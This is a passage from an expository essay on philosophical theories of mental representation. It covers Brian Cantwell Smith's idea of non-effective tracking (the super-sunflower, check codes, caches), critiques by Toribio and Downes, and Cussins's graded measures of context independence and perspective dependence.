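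The two sides disagree about whether the channel represents the next stretch of track, and intuitions are unlikely to settle the matter. Gładziejewski thinks the concept of representation has typical examples but no strict definition, and that a mechanism that meets all four of his conditions works enough like a map to count as a representation. But when he introduces Ramsey's job description challenge, he mentions fuel gauges alongside maps as things that people ordinarily recognise as representations. A fuel gauge, unlike a map, is useless once it is disconnected from its target. A defender of decouplability could reply that the gauge represents the fuel only because a driver reads it, and that the driver can go on thinking about the fuel after leaving the car.

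## How does Brian Cantwell Smith explain representation by partial disconnection?

Brian Cantwell Smith built a theory of representation on cases in which a subject loses contact with an object, stays roughly coordinated with it, and later regains contact. For example, a driver who has parked the car may still worry about the fuel, having read the gauge an hour ago, and will read it again tomorrow. Smith came to philosophy from computer science and held a chair at the University of Toronto until his death in 2025, as his friend Melanie Mitchell recalls in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*.

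His book *On the Origin of Objects* (1996) tries to explain how the world comes to be divided into creatures on one side and suns, trees and mice on the other, which is a much larger aim than giving a criterion for representation. Most theories take this division for granted and ask how states of the creatures come to be about the other things. Smith thought that anyone who assumes the division at the start of a theory will only find it again at the end, and he called this an inscription error. Toribio (1999), in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, gives an example from artificial intelligence. The program AM was very successful in mathematics, but its programmer, Douglas Lenat, later conceded that this was mainly because the programming language Lisp already had so much mathematics implicit in it.

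### Two worlds without representation

*The middle distance* (Keer, 2019) presents together two worlds that Smith imagines, in which representation could never arise. The first consists of interlocking gears that all turn together without slipping. This world contains plenty of information, since anyone who knew the position of one gear could work out the position of every other, but no gear can move alone. Someone planning a room can slide paper sofas around a floor plan because the real sofas stay where they are, whereas in the gear world, moving the paper would move the furniture.

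The second world consists of particles that drift through a void and never interact. Each moves independently, but nothing could ever coordinate their movements. Two might happen to drift side by side forever, so that their positions always matched, but the match would be an accident and nothing in that world would depend on it.

The actual world lies between these extremes. It has what Smith calls "flex or slop", a slack that lets some parts move without much affecting the others. Musicians can play loud jazz in Helsinki without disturbing monks in a Montana monastery. Holliday, in *New Philosophy for a New Millennium*, explains that effects normally dissipate as they spread, whereas in a set of gears the smallest movement reaches every part. Slack also makes representation easy, since a computer can rearrange a few bits without rearranging whatever they stand for. Smith calls this intermediate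 condition, neither fully coupled nor fully disconnected, the middle distance.

The two worlds show that representation needs some slack somewhere, but not that each representation must be able to lose contact with its target. The sticking fuel gauge has that slack, but it can't do its job without the tank. To get from slack to decouplability, Smith needs cases in which the break in contact serves some purpose.

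### A sunflower, a check code and a cache

Smith's best-known example is an invented plant, the "super-sunflower", which grows among California redwoods. In his story, ordinary sunflowers follow the sun across the sky but stop or droop when it goes behind a tree, and need time to find it again. The super-sunflower keeps turning while the sun is out of sight, at about ¼° a minute, which is roughly the sun's apparent speed (360° in 24 hours).

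Suppose a redwood hides the sun for 40 minutes. The sun moves 0.25 × 40 = 10° in that time, so an ordinary flower that has stood still is now 10° behind. A super-sunflower with exactly the right rate has also turned 10° and faces the sun as it comes out. If its rate is 10 per cent too slow, at 0.225° a minute, it has turned 9° and is 1° behind. In general, where *r* is the flower's rate in degrees per minute and *t* is the number of minutes in shade:

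**error = |r − 0.25| × t**

When the sun returns, its light acts on the plant again and removes the error. If the light can turn either flower at 1° a minute, the flower gains on the moving sun by 0.75° a minute. The ordinary flower takes 13 minutes and 20 seconds to catch up, while the slow super-sunflower takes 1 minute and 20 seconds. Even a badly tuned super-sunflower does better than a flower that stands still, provided it turns the right way and at less than twice the sun's speed. Without regular correction by the light, the errors from each period of shade would add up.

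Smith calls what the plant does in the shade "non-effective tracking". He takes "effective" from the theory of computation and uses it for whatever can have causal effects. The tracking is effective while sunlight is turning the plant, and becomes non-effective when the plant keeps following the sun without being turned by its light. The super-sunflower therefore meets the working criterion for decouplability, as long as no other sign of the sun's position reaches it.

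The second example is a computer that stores a 32-bit word along with a check code recording how many of the bits are ones. The count can take 33 values, from 0 to 32, so the code needs 6 bits. In Keer's example, the word contains 19 ones and the code is 010011, which is 19 in binary. If a cosmic ray later changes a one to a zero, the word contains only 18 ones but the code is still 19, and the mismatch shows that the word has been corrupted.

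The code must not change at random, or the computer would keep finding errors that weren't there. It also must not always change with the word, because the ray would then change the code from 19 to 18 and leave no mismatch to find. Smith remarks that people rarely notice this second requirement because the whole arrangement presupposes it. The code also tracks only one feature of the word, the number of ones. If the ray changes a one to a zero and a zero to a one, the count is still 19 and the damage goes undetected.

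The third example is a file cache, a nearby copy of data from a slower store. The copy is useful only if it usually matches the original. But if reading the original takes 100 milliseconds and reading the copy takes 1, checking the original before every reading would make each reading take at least 100 milliseconds, and the cache would save no time. The system therefore has to let the copy go out of date for a while and make the two match again later.

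In all three cases, things start in contact, separate, stay coordinated, and finally undergo what Smith, as quoted by Keer, calls "effective reconnection or reconciliation". The cases differ in what has to be corrected. When the sunflower is 1° behind, it has to move. When the copy in the cache differs from the original, the copy usually needs replacing. When the check code differs from the word, the computer normally treats the word as faulty. The code is useful because it preserves a fact about the word as it used to be, so its target is best understood as the original word rather than the damaged one beside it. That original no longer exists and cannot act on the code, so the code is more clearly decoupled than Smith's talk of a word and its code might suggest.

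Smith treats disconnection differently in *Computational Reflections*, a late draft of a book about computing. A program that simulates traffic in Bangalore would still simulate it if someone put the computer inside a lead vault. Smith concludes that being about something is not an effective relation, since no physical barrier can block it. He adds that if reference had to be effective, people could not reason about hypothetical situations or even have fantasies. He is surely right that some representations survive the loss of contact. But the defender of decouplability also has to show that a state that could not survive this loss isn't about anything, and the vault example gives no reason to believe that.

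### From tracking to objects

Smith calls non-effective tracking the "forerunner of semantics", and doesn't claim that sunflowers and caches represent things in the full sense. According to Keer, he accepts that his three examples are too simple to have much genuine content. Most of the second half of the book is about what has to be added for full representation.

Smith's central notion is registration, his word for taking the world to be a certain way. People can register something without picking it out as an object. Someone who says "it's raining" registers rain without having in mind any particular thing that rains. In Holliday's example, the Count of Monte Cristo, thrown into the sea in a sack, registers the sea, but hardly as one individual thing among others. Smith wants to know how this vague registration leads to registering objects, such as *the* sun or *that* fish.

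Smith begins with two regions of the world, the s-region and the o-region. They will become the subject and the object, but he thinks it would be an inscription error to call them that yet. At first they are coupled, as an ordinary sunflower is to the sun. When a tree comes between sunflower and sun, the sun carries on as before, so any adjustment that keeps the two aligned has to happen in the plant. Smith says that the s-region takes *responsibility* for the coordination, which at this stage means only that the s-region does the adjusting. Holliday quotes him as calling this asymmetry "the origin of reasoning, representation, and syntax".

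The break also makes a new kind of error possible. As Toribio explains the argument, a mechanism that has lost contact with the thing it is supposed to follow isn't guaranteed to mimic it perfectly. For example, the slow super-sunflower is 1° behind after 40 minutes. But this is only one source of error, since the fuel gauge can be wrong while still in contact with the petrol.

In a passage Keer quotes, Smith says that simple trackers *compensate* for the separation but do not yet *exploit* it. The super-sunflower makes up for the loss of light and would be no worse off if the light had never gone. Smith's account of objects depends on the further step of exploiting the separation. To register an object as an object, the s-region has to use the separation to "push the relational stability out onto the world".

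The text is obscure at this point. Smith gives no further example as simple as the sunflower, and Keer finds the passage opaque and gets lost in what follows. The most helpful thing in the book is probably a metaphor, which Hugh Clapin summarises in an extract reproduced by Corazzon in *Brian Cantwell Smith On the Origins of Objects*. An acrobat leaps around a stage while keeping the beam of a torch on one spot, which takes large and constant adjustments of the arm.

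For example, when someone walks around a statue, their view of it changes with every step. If they discount the changes that come from their own walking, they are left with one statue that hasn't moved. At first, only the relation between the walker and the statue was stable, and it took constant adjustment to keep it so. Now the walker treats the stability as belonging to the statue. Smith seems to think that the subject emerges in the same process. Toribio quotes his suggestion that it begins as a "long-term integral or aggregate" of whatever it has to compensate for, which here would be the walker's own movements.

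Anders, a commenter on Keer's post, gives a different illustration. Someone who sees fish in a stream can leave, collect bait, a rod and a net, ask a friend to heat a pan, and come back to catch the fish. While out of sight of the stream, they can do useful things that they couldn't do if they only responded to what was in front of them. The errands make sense together only if there are fish that remain in the stream. David Chapman, another commenter, thinks the example is right, and takes Smith's puzzling phrase "cross-cutting extension" to mean roughly that an object has to remain the same object over time.

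If this reading is correct, exploiting the separation has much in common with Sterelny's response breadth, because the same state guides both the choice of bait and the request for a hot pan. But Smith doesn't say how many uses are enough, or whether one long and complicated task would be enough. The fish story makes the distinction between compensating and exploiting understandable, but it doesn't provide a test for difficult cases.

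The work does not all have to happen inside one creature. Smith includes instruments, documents, institutions and social practices among the things that help people to register objects. He also thinks the work of staying coordinated helps to make a patch of the world into one object, so objects do not exist in finished form before anyone refers to them. Because that work is never finished, Smith concludes that no representation is completely independent of its context.

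### Is it enough to run on without the cause?

Plants, animals, and some bacteria have circadian clocks, which are internal rhythms with a period of about a day. These rhythms continue in constant darkness. If a mouse's clock has a period of 23½ hours, the mouse will become active half an hour earlier each day in the dark, and after eight days it will be four hours early. Normally, light resets the clock daily, so the error doesn't build up. The super-sunflower's error grows and disappears in the same way.

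Real sunflowers have such a clock and are rather like Smith's imaginary ones. Young sunflowers do follow the sun, though Smith introduced the idea as a myth. Vandenbrink, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Turning heads*, describe how the developing heads track the sun from east to west during the day, swing back at night, and face east in anticipation of dawn. The tracking stops when the plant flowers. A University of Virginia news report describes an experiment in which plants followed an artificial light reliably, and returned at night, only when the artificial day was close to 24 hours long. They couldn't adapt to a 30-hour day. If the plants had only been following the light, a slower light should have been no harder to follow. The nightly return is especially close to Smith's example, because the plant gets ready for a sun that is below the horizon.

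A clock that keeps going doesn't necessarily represent the time of day, since plenty of things keep going after their causes have stopped, and we don't usually say that they represent anything. Smith can exclude a fan that spins for a while after a power cut, because its blades don't stay in step with anything. Two satellites that rockets have put into the same orbit are harder to exclude, because each goes on matching the other's motion without acting on it. But Smith also requires the coordination to matter to the existence or well-being of the system, so he can exclude the satellites too, provided that nothing depends on their staying together.

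| System | Runs on without its cause | Stays in step with something | Benefits from staying in step | Renewed contact corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan after a power cut | yes | no | no | no |
| Two satellites in one orbit | yes | yes | no | no |
| Super-sunflower | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Circadian clock | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These conditions exclude *mere* inertia, but a system could meet them by means of inertia. Imagine a sunflower with a heavy head on an almost frictionless stem. Sunlight sets the head turning at ¼° a minute, and when the sun goes behind a tree, the head coasts, turning 10° in 40 minutes as the super-sunflower does. If such plants spread because coasting kept them facing the sun, they would satisfy all four conditions. Since the mechanism can be the same, any difference between Smith's first stage and inertia must lie in what the continued turning is for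 and how it fits into the plant's life.

In a later paper, "Rehabilitating Representation", Smith put more weight on this normative element. Downes (2009), in *Notes on Brian Cantwell Smith, Rehabilitating Representation*, quotes Smith's definition that a representational system exploits what is local and effective to behave appropriately towards what is distant. Downes objects that "appropriately" already implies that the system has goals. He argues that a coiled spring doesn't represent the state that would release it, because a spring cannot misrepresent anything. In Downes's view, one thing represents another only because a third party interprets it that way.

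Smith has a good reply about the spring, which doesn't adjust itself to stay in step with anything. Downes's objection to "appropriately" is more serious, but the super-sunflower may not need an interpreter to decide what counts as appropriate. Natural selection could set the standard, since super-sunflowers that turn at the right rate get more light than those that don't. This answer is respectable, but many other theories of representation also use it, and it isn't specific to disconnection, since an ordinary sunflower also turns towards the light because turning helped its ancestors to grow.

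The circadian clock also meets this standard. It can even be wrong, as when a traveller lands in Tokyo with a body clock still set to London time. It also meets Haugeland's three conditions if we read the third as requiring only a systematic correspondence, because different phases of the rhythm correspond to different times of day. Some philosophers accept this result. Bechtel observes that biologists, as well as neuroscientists, appeal to representations to explain how organisms coordinate their behaviour with the world, and he uses the clock as his example. Viera (2020), in *The Sense of Time*, argues that many animals, including all mammals, have a genuine sensory system for time based on the circadian system.

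One could accept that a sunflower's clock represents the time of day, and that sunflowers therefore represent things without having minds. But then decoupling, even together with a biological function, would not pick out *mental* representation. Alternatively, one could deny that the clock represents anything, and conclude that it meets a condition that is necessary for representation but not sufficient. Smith's remarks about forerunners suggest that he would take something like the second view.

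When we apply the criterion to the clock, we have to be careful about what counts as the target. Smith points out that being four o'clock is not an effective property, meaning that the hour itself can't act on a plant the way light and warmth can. If the target is only the time of day, the clock is trivially decoupled from it, as an intention is from its outcome. The test is informative only because the target also includes the usual signs of the hour. Constant darkness removes the most important of these signs, yet the clock continues to guide the animal fairly well for some days.

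Smith's distinction between compensating and exploiting might still separate the clock from a person who plans. In another passage Downes quotes, Smith says that non-effective tracking relies on time passing for the agent and its surroundings at once. The super-sunflower stays aligned because it turns while the sun moves. It cannot run through the afternoon in advance to find out where the sun will be at six, then return to its present position. The clock can prepare a plant for dawn, but only by reaching the right phase at the right hour. The person who has seen the fish can think at noon about cooking it that evening, decide that the pan is too small, and think it through again with another pan.

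This suggests a more definite version of Smith's second stage, in which a system exploits the separation only if it can use its state out of step with the target. Smith doesn't explicitly state this version, and it is more demanding than decouplability because it in effect requires a form of offline use. It at least explains why the clock seems to fall short even though it runs well in the dark.

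### Did Smith earn his starting point?

Toribio's main criticism concerns the s-region and the o-region. Smith held that a theory should not privilege any assumption without explaining where it came from and what the theory gives up by adopting it. He presents the two regions as temporary devices, but Toribio complains that readers must wait until the last chapter for his final account, and that even then it isn't clear whether Smith has derived the division between subject and object or merely renamed it.

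She clarifies the point by comparing Smith's view with dynamical systems theory, which describes a system by its path through a space of possible states. Stable patterns called attractors can emerge in this space, much as objects are supposed to emerge from Smith's flux, but only after the theorist has chosen which quantities the dimensions of the space will measure. A dynamical theorist can simply make that choice, but Smith's own rule seems to prevent him from doing so.

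In a reply to Daniel Dennett, published in Clapin's collection *Philosophy of Mental Representation* (2002), Smith explained why he accepted such a strict rule. By Smith's account, Dennett had asked why he didn't just assume particles, tables, mountains and galaxies, as science does. Smith answered, in passages reproduced by Corazzon, that he had tried something similar in the 1980s, when he wanted to classify symbols, models, simulations and other types of representation while holding fixed the things they represented. But small changes in how he divided up those things "wreaked havoc" with the classification. He concluded that whether something counts as an object depends partly on whether a subject treats it as one, so a theory of representation that assumes objects is circular.

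He also doubted that science is committed to objects in the way Dennett supposed. When an amoeba splits, biologists don't need to decide whether one amoeba has died and two have been born, or whether one of the two is the original. Smith owned an ancient redwood with large clumps of shoots growing around its base, some 50 feet high, and he thought that scientists had no answer to how many trees were there and didn't need one.

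These examples are persuasive that we can explain how a redwood grows without settling how many trees it is, but they don't show that a theory of representation has to begin with no division at all. To explain the super-sunflower, we only need to distinguish roughly between the part of the world that turns and the part whose light has gone, and we can revise the boundary later if necessary. Smith's positive account, too, relies on the subject, which is one of the things he had set out to derive. He tells Dennett that what it is to be an object depends on the "intentional life practices of the objectifying subject". He would say that subject and object arise together, but Toribio finds that he says very little about how.

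This criticism damages Smith's metaphysics more than his account of disconnection. A reader who simply assumes that there are plants and suns can accept the middle distance, the three examples and the asymmetry of responsibility without the flux. Such a reader must make one adjustment, because the decouplability criterion is about particular internal states. Toribio thinks that Smith drops the notion of an inner vehicle and focuses instead on what the whole system can do in its surroundings. That may overstate the point, since Holliday quotes Smith describing representation as what we get when we project registration onto "the subject or vehicle". But in the sunflower example, Smith is more interested in the plant's continued alignment than in which state of the stem produces it.

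Toribio's other main criticism is about concepts and inference, and it applies even if we borrow only the modest part of the theory. Someone who believes that the fish are in the stream, and that the stream freezes in January, can infer that the fish will be hard to catch in January. The inference works only if "stream" makes the same contribution to both beliefs. Toribio doubts that Smith's objects and properties, which need constant work to hold them steady, are stable enough for this. She also sees no way for him to say, without circularity, which inferences belong to a concept's meaning and which merely reflect what someone happens to know about streams.

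Smith answers that we pick out properties and relations by the same processes of separation and long-distance coordination that we use for individual things. Toribio calls this disappointing and suggests that he might do better to follow Robert Brandom, who explains inference by social practices in which people hold one another to what they have said. Smith does appeal to social practices, but Toribio finds his treatment of them vague and metaphorical. He explains how light corrects a sunflower that has turned too slowly much more clearly than he explains what corrects a person who draws the wrong conclusion about fish in January, when the stream is miles away and still flowing.

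## Does independence from context come in degrees?

Smith thought that no representation is completely independent of its context. This can reasonably be read as the view that context independence comes in degrees, though his own words are less definite. In the conclusion of *On the Origin of Objects*, which Corazzon reproduces, he describes knowledge as partial, perspectival and "never wholly extricable" from its historical, cultural, social and material context. In this passage he denies that anyone reaches complete independence, but he doesn't explain how to compare two representations that both fall short of it.

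Smith came closer to describing a scale in an earlier paper, "Varieties of Self-Reference" (1986). He argued that what a representation signifies depends partly on its circumstances, including the other representations in the same system and the world around that system. Suppose someone writes "dentist, noon" in the margin of a newspaper. The note works for the writer that morning, but anyone who finds it next year won't know whose appointment it was or on which day. If the writer adds a name and a date, the note will work for more readers on more occasions.

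In the paper's abstract, Smith argues that this dependence makes local inference easier and connects representation with action, but also limits what a system can express, generalise and communicate. He proposes that a system able to represent itself can make explicit some of what it had left implicit, and so "partially escape" its circumstances. The note's escape is also partial, since even the dated version depends on an unstated calendar and time zone.

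Toribio states the conclusion more strongly than Smith does in these passages. On her reading, his theory turns the idea of a completely context-independent representation into "a kind of theoretical fiction".

### Work that is never finished

Toribio bases this reading on Smith's account of objects, in which a subject must keep compensating for changes in order to hold an object steady, like the acrobat with the torch. In his reply to Dennett, Smith added that being an object is being a patch of the world that someone has successfully abstracted from its endless detail, and that what counts as success depends on the project. For example, a courier may treat a café and its terrace as one place, while an inspector enforcing a smoking ban treats them as two. Neither has made a mistake, and a third project might need yet another boundary. We can reconstruct the argument like this:

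1. A representation of an object keeps its content only while someone or something holds the object steady.
2. That work depends on circumstances, and nobody ever finishes it.
3. So no representation keeps its content whatever the circumstances.

The argument is fairly convincing if its conclusion is only that nothing *guarantees* constant content. It doesn't follow that the content varies. For example, a word might need a community of speakers to sustain its meaning and still mean the same thing in every conversation they have.

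Something can depend completely on one background condition and still be constant across all the variations that matter to its users. Toribio's own discussion of context includes a good example, which she takes from Haugeland. A piece of wood is a queen in chess because of its role in the game, not because of what it is made of. Its identity as a queen therefore depends entirely on a context, the practice of playing chess, but it moves the same way in every game.

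We should therefore distinguish independence across all *possible* contexts from independence across the contexts a system actually encounters. Smith gives good reasons to doubt that any representation has the first kind, but those reasons don't show how much of the second kind a representation can have.

### Symbols that mean the same in every thought

Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the opposing view, held that people think in a language-like system of inner symbols, and that a symbol contributes the same content to every thought in which it occurs. Inference seems to require something like this. Someone who thinks that the stream is cold and deep can infer that it is cold. If "cold" got its content partly from the symbols around it, removing "deep" could change what "cold" meant, and the conclusion might not follow.

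This is a good argument for constancy from one step of an inference to the next, which is the kind of constancy Toribio doubted Smith's theory could provide. But the argument doesn't require "cold" to have had the same content last year, or to have it in every possible situation. Similarly, a carpenter's ruler has to stay the same length while the carpenter measures and cuts a shelf, but it doesn't matter much if the ruler shrinks over the following decade.

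Smith responds similarly to the formal tradition, which holds that we can define the operations on symbols independently of what the symbols mean. In a passage of "Rehabilitating Representation" that Downes quotes, Smith calls this view "wrong, because too extreme", but adds that it rests on a profound insight, that meaning has no causal power of its own. He doesn't deny that symbols can be fairly detached from what they are about.

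What counts as the same thing can depend on the task even for numbers, which might seem to be an exception to Smith's claim. David Chapman, in the comments on *The middle distance*, points out that programmers have to ask whether the integer 0 is the same object as the decimal 0.0, a question mathematicians never raise. In many programming languages, dividing by the integer stops the program, while dividing by the decimal returns infinity. Chapman takes Smith to be arguing that if we can't settle such questions for numbers, we can't hope to settle them for eggplants. It is less clear from the programming example that the thought that two minus two is zero is unstable.

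### Evans's generality constraint

Gareth Evans gave a more precise account of what it takes for thoughts to have reusable parts. According to his generality constraint, a person who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, anyone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is friendly must also be able to think that John is friendly.

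In *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity*, Cussins (1992) traces the constraint to Frege's logic. To understand "everyone in the stadium is happy", I have to know what it would be for any person there to be happy, including people I have never met. So my grasp of "happy" can't be tied to any particular person. Evans concluded that thinking that John is happy uses two separable abilities, one for thinking about John and one for thinking about happiness, and that each is available for other thoughts. He also required that the same state help to explain why a person can think that John is happy and why they can think that he is friendly.

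The constraint is about what a thinker can conceive, so someone who fails to form a thought because they are exhausted or uninterested doesn't violate it. The constraint describes one form of context independence, where the context is the rest of the thought. "John" must make the same contribution whether "happy" or "friendly" comes next.

But a thought can have this independence while depending heavily on the thinker's surroundings. Someone looking at a cup can think that *that cup* is full, that it is cracked and that it belongs to Anna. The thought's parts recombine freely, although "that cup" picks out this cup only because the person is looking at it. Evans's constraint is therefore compatible with much of what Smith says about situations. Smith's view conflicts with it only on whether anybody's abilities are ever as cleanly separable as the constraint requires.

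### Can generality be partial?

Imagine a creature that can pick out three places (the pond, the ridge and the wood) and three properties (wet, safe and crowded). There are nine possible thoughts about which place has which property. Suppose the creature can think only six of them, because it cannot consider whether the ridge is wet or crowded, or whether the wood is safe. We could say that its generality is 6/9, or about 0.67.

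Cussins gives a reason to take such intermediate cases seriously. In one of his examples, an animal is sensitive to a place only through its thick, leafy trees. If the trees have gone, the animal doesn't wrongly take the place to be wooded, because it can no longer pick out the place at all. This counts against saying that the animal represents the place as wooded. Now suppose that the animal can also recognise the place by its damp, brown ground. It can then be wrong about the trees, but only when it identifies the place by the ground. Cussins concludes that the possibility of error is partly present, and that it grows as the ability to identify the place depends less on the property in question.

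A defender of Evans could accept these facts and still deny that the animals have partial thoughts. On this view, an animal that can't separate the place from the trees has a single unstructured state, which we misdescribe when we translate it as "that place is wooded". It has a thought only once it can separate them completely. But this reply puts the damp-ground animal, which can be wrong in some circumstances, in the same category as an animal that can never be wrong about the place. We can reserve the word "thought" for the ideal case, but we would then need another word for the differences among states that fall short of it.

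But counting combinations isn't a satisfactory measure by itself. Cussins describes a simple marine animal that can detect only whether the water in front of it or behind it is warm, cold, bubbly or clear. It can swim forwards or backwards. Four features and two directions give eight combinations, and the animal would score 8/8 because it can register them all. But Cussins thinks applying the generality constraint here would be inappropriate, because "in front" only prompts the animal to move and doesn't identify a place for it. The animal has no way to come back to the same place and find that it is now cold.

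Cussins follows the philosopher Peter Strawson in calling this kind of content *feature-placing*. Like Smith's "it's raining", it doesn't attribute anything to a particular thing. One sign of this is that "wet here" and "wet not here" need not contradict each other, since part of the surrounding area may be wet and part dry. They would contradict each other only if they were about the same definite region. The creature with the pond, ridge and wood therefore has something that the marine animal lacks, although the marine animal fills a larger share of its table.

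### Cussins's measure of perspective dependence

Cussins made the idea of degrees more precise, starting with navigation. He asks from how many places in a territory an animal can reach a goal. The animal recognises the goal when it perceives it, but has no information about how it got to its starting point, as if it had come up through a manhole after a journey underground. It must reach the goal in a reasonable time without searching the whole territory.

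The set of starting points from which the animal succeeds is its *zone of competence*. Cussins then defines what he calls the PD ratio, for perspective dependence:

**PD ratio = area of the zone of competence ÷ area of the whole territory**

The name is confusing because a higher ratio means less dependence on perspective. At a ratio of 1, the animal can reach the goal from anywhere.

Suppose the territory is a field of 10 × 10 squares, labelled by column and row, with the food at (3, 3). The animal can see two squares in every direction, including diagonally. At first it can reach the food only from the 5 × 5 block of squares from which it can see the food, so its ratio is 25/100, or 0.25.

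The animal then learns to use a tree at (5, 5). It can see the food from the tree, so it can now reach the food from anywhere within sight of the tree. This adds 25 squares, but 9 of them were already in the zone, so the total is 41. A rock at (7, 7), from which the tree is visible, raises the total to 57. Cussins calls the tree and the rock homing landmarks, because each leads either to the goal or to another homing landmark. The animal also recognises a post at (8, 2), but this doesn't help, since it can't see the food, the tree or the rock from there.

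Finally, the animal learns to search. If it starts one square outside a zone it knows, it can find its way in. This makes the post useful, because the post stands diagonally next to the area from which the tree is visible.

| What the animal can do | Squares from which it reaches the food | PD ratio |
|---|---|---|
| See the food | 25 | 0.25 |
| Also use the tree | 41 | 0.41 |
| Also use the rock | 57 | 0.57 |
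| Also recognise the post | 57 | 0.57 |
| Also search one square beyond each zone | 92 | 0.92 |

This measure has a clear procedure and shows that at least one form of independence comes in degrees, but it has some limitations.

The ratio depends on what we count as the territory, which Cussins says we should fix by reference to the animal's circumstances. If we double the field by adding 100 squares in which the animal is lost, the ratio it has before learning to search falls from 0.57 to 0.285, though its abilities haven't changed. The ratio also depends on the goal. If we move the food to the corner at (10, 1), then without searching the same animal can reach it from only 20 squares, because only the post leads there. Cussins says that in the best case the animal has no privileged starting points, wherever the goal is, but his definition doesn't include a way to combine the results for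 different goals when the animal falls short of that.

A more serious limitation is that the ratio counts successes without regard to how the animal achieves them. If the food smelled so strongly that the animal could follow the scent from any square, its PD ratio would be 1, even though the food would be acting on it throughout the journey. The animal's success would be completely independent of its starting point, but there would be no decoupling. We could correct for this by counting only squares from which the animal can't perceive the food. The animal with the tree and the rock succeeds from 57 − 25 = 32 of the remaining 75 squares, a corrected ratio of about 0.43. With the strong smell, there would be no squares left to test, which seems the right result.

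Even the corrected ratio doesn't show that the animal has anything like a map. It might have learned to walk to the tree when it sees the rock, and to the food when it sees the tree. To find out, we would have to look at how the animal's internal states relate to each other.

Ronald Chrisley pursued this question in work from 1993 and a sequel, using a connectionist map-learner, a network of simple connected units. The network learned to predict what it would sense after making a given move from a given place. Through training, such a network's states for places can become more objective, in roughly Cussins's sense. Suppose a network can reach the same spot by going north and then east, or east and then north. Early in training, the two routes may leave it in quite different states, so if it finds water after taking one route, it won't predict water after taking the other. If further training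 brings the two states together, whatever it learns by one route becomes available by the other. We could measure its progress by the share of such pairs of routes that lead to the same prediction. This would test an internal state's independence from one kind of context, the route, whereas the PD ratio only tests whether the animal arrives.

### Why Cussins wanted a second scale

Cussins introduced the navigation case to clarify what it is to understand an object or a property. He thought this also involves finding one's way around, though among experiences and possible actions instead of squares in a field. Someone who understands what a mug is can get from seeing it to grasping it, and from grasping it to drinking. The PD ratio would then measure how much of this space a person can navigate, whatever their starting point. Cussins rejected the view that a concept is simply a content with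 a ratio of 1, though he thought it tempting.

One of his reasons, adapted from the linguist George Lakoff, is that people imagine anger in very different ways. We may picture John hopping mad, Joan letting off steam and Jill smouldering for days. A person might find their way around each of these images well, so the ratio is high for all of them. But the high ratios wouldn't explain why all three people have the *same* property. Someone could equally have treated letting off steam and smouldering as two different emotions.

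In Cussins's view, the missing element is *stabilisation*, an idea he takes from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Latour's example is the Kodak camera. Early photographers opened up their cameras and did their own coating and developing, so they had to deal with many separate parts. The automatic Kodak had even more parts, but its owner could treat it as one thing. Similarly, a word such as "angry" lets people use a collection of experiences as a unit without going through the details each time.

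Cussins gives an example of how this can break down. He has no trouble thinking that his cousin Harry is a judge, because Harry is mature, cautious and occasionally in the newspapers for doing what judges do. But when a young Frenchman said that his girlfriend, in her early twenties, was training to be a judge, Cussins assumed that the man had chosen the wrong English word. He then learned that people in France do train for the job, and he had to rework his understanding of what a judge is. He denies that he simply acquired a second concept, "judge in France", because he came to see that the woman could have the same property he had always attributed to Harry.

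Cussins suggests measuring stabilisation by comparing the sentences that someone can understand without such reworking with those that require it. If 18 sentences about judges need no reworking and 2 do, the ratio is 18/2 = 9. But he says the measure varies between 0 and 1, so he presumably means the share of sentences that need no reworking, 18/20 = 0.9. As with the territory, the figure depends heavily on which sentences we include. A list drawn from English newspapers would give a higher figure than one that included French ones.

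PD ratio and stabilisation can vary independently. People can recognise a contorted posture in themselves and others and get into it reliably, but they usually have no word for it, so it has a high PD ratio and low stabilisation. According to Cussins, pain has a low PD ratio and high stabilisation. It has a familiar name, but people don't experience their pains as public things that others could approach from another angle.

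Cussins also wanted two scales because a single scale would put full generality at the top, and we would judge every other creature by how close it came to that ideal. With two scales, he could describe objectivity as a way of moving between them. People stabilise a concept, find that it no longer works in new circumstances, reopen it and stabilise it again. On a graph of the two scales, this looks like a spiral. The story about the judge makes the idea plausible, because a person who could never reopen the concept would have more stability but a worse understanding. But Cussins describes objectivity as the capacity to spiral "appropriately" and gives no measure of that, so objectivity is less well defined than the two scales that are supposed to explain it.

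### Would complete independence be an improvement?

Smith claims that complete independence from context can't be achieved. Cussins later made the stronger claim that it wouldn't be an ideal even if we could achieve it. In *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought*, he imagines a being he calls a Fregean Angel, whose thought contains no point of view. Nothing is to the Angel's left or within its reach, and it doesn't learn about the world by acting in it. The whole world is laid out for it in a fixed frame, like shapes in a drawing, and it identifies each thing by its position in the frame.

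Cussins distinguishes thoughts that are *relative* to a frame of reference from those that are *dependent* on one. A thought about Piggy, the character in *Lord of the Flies*, depends on the novel, because there is no way to find Piggy except through the story. The address "number 12, 32nd Street" is relative to the street grid, but a person looking for the house doesn't depend on the grid, because they can also use a map, a friend's directions, a memory of the front door or the help of a passer-by. If one of these sources is wrong, the person can use the others to correct it, and can even discover that the street numbering is mistaken.

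The Angel has only its frame, so it could never find out that the frame was wrong. Cussins argues that it therefore couldn't distinguish an actual world from a fictional one. This seems right about a being with a single frame and no other source of information. It is less clear that every being without a point of view would be limited in this way, since an Angel with several independent frames might be able to check them against each other. Cussins could reply that an Angel able to line up its frames would in some sense be located among them.

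His positive proposal, which doesn't depend on the Angel, is that objectivity consists in the ability to coordinate many frames, each of which may depend heavily on the thinker's situation. He also finds support in Evans, who wrote that nothing can be a cognitive map unless its owner can use it as a map, which requires connecting it with the world as perceived. A thinker with no point of view would have no use for a marker of its own location on the map.

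This fits well with Smith's 1986 paper, in which he wanted a system to move back and forth between local action and detached reasoning. Cussins names Smith among his influences, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. But it does suggest that we should ask whether a representation is independent *enough* of context for the tasks at hand.

### Do detectors and maps differ in kind?

A parallel dispute concerns detectors and structural representations. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argue that the two differ in kind. On their account, a structural representation helps its user succeed because the relations among its parts match relations in the target, whereas a detector helps because the right condition triggers it. Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro hold that the two differ only in degree.

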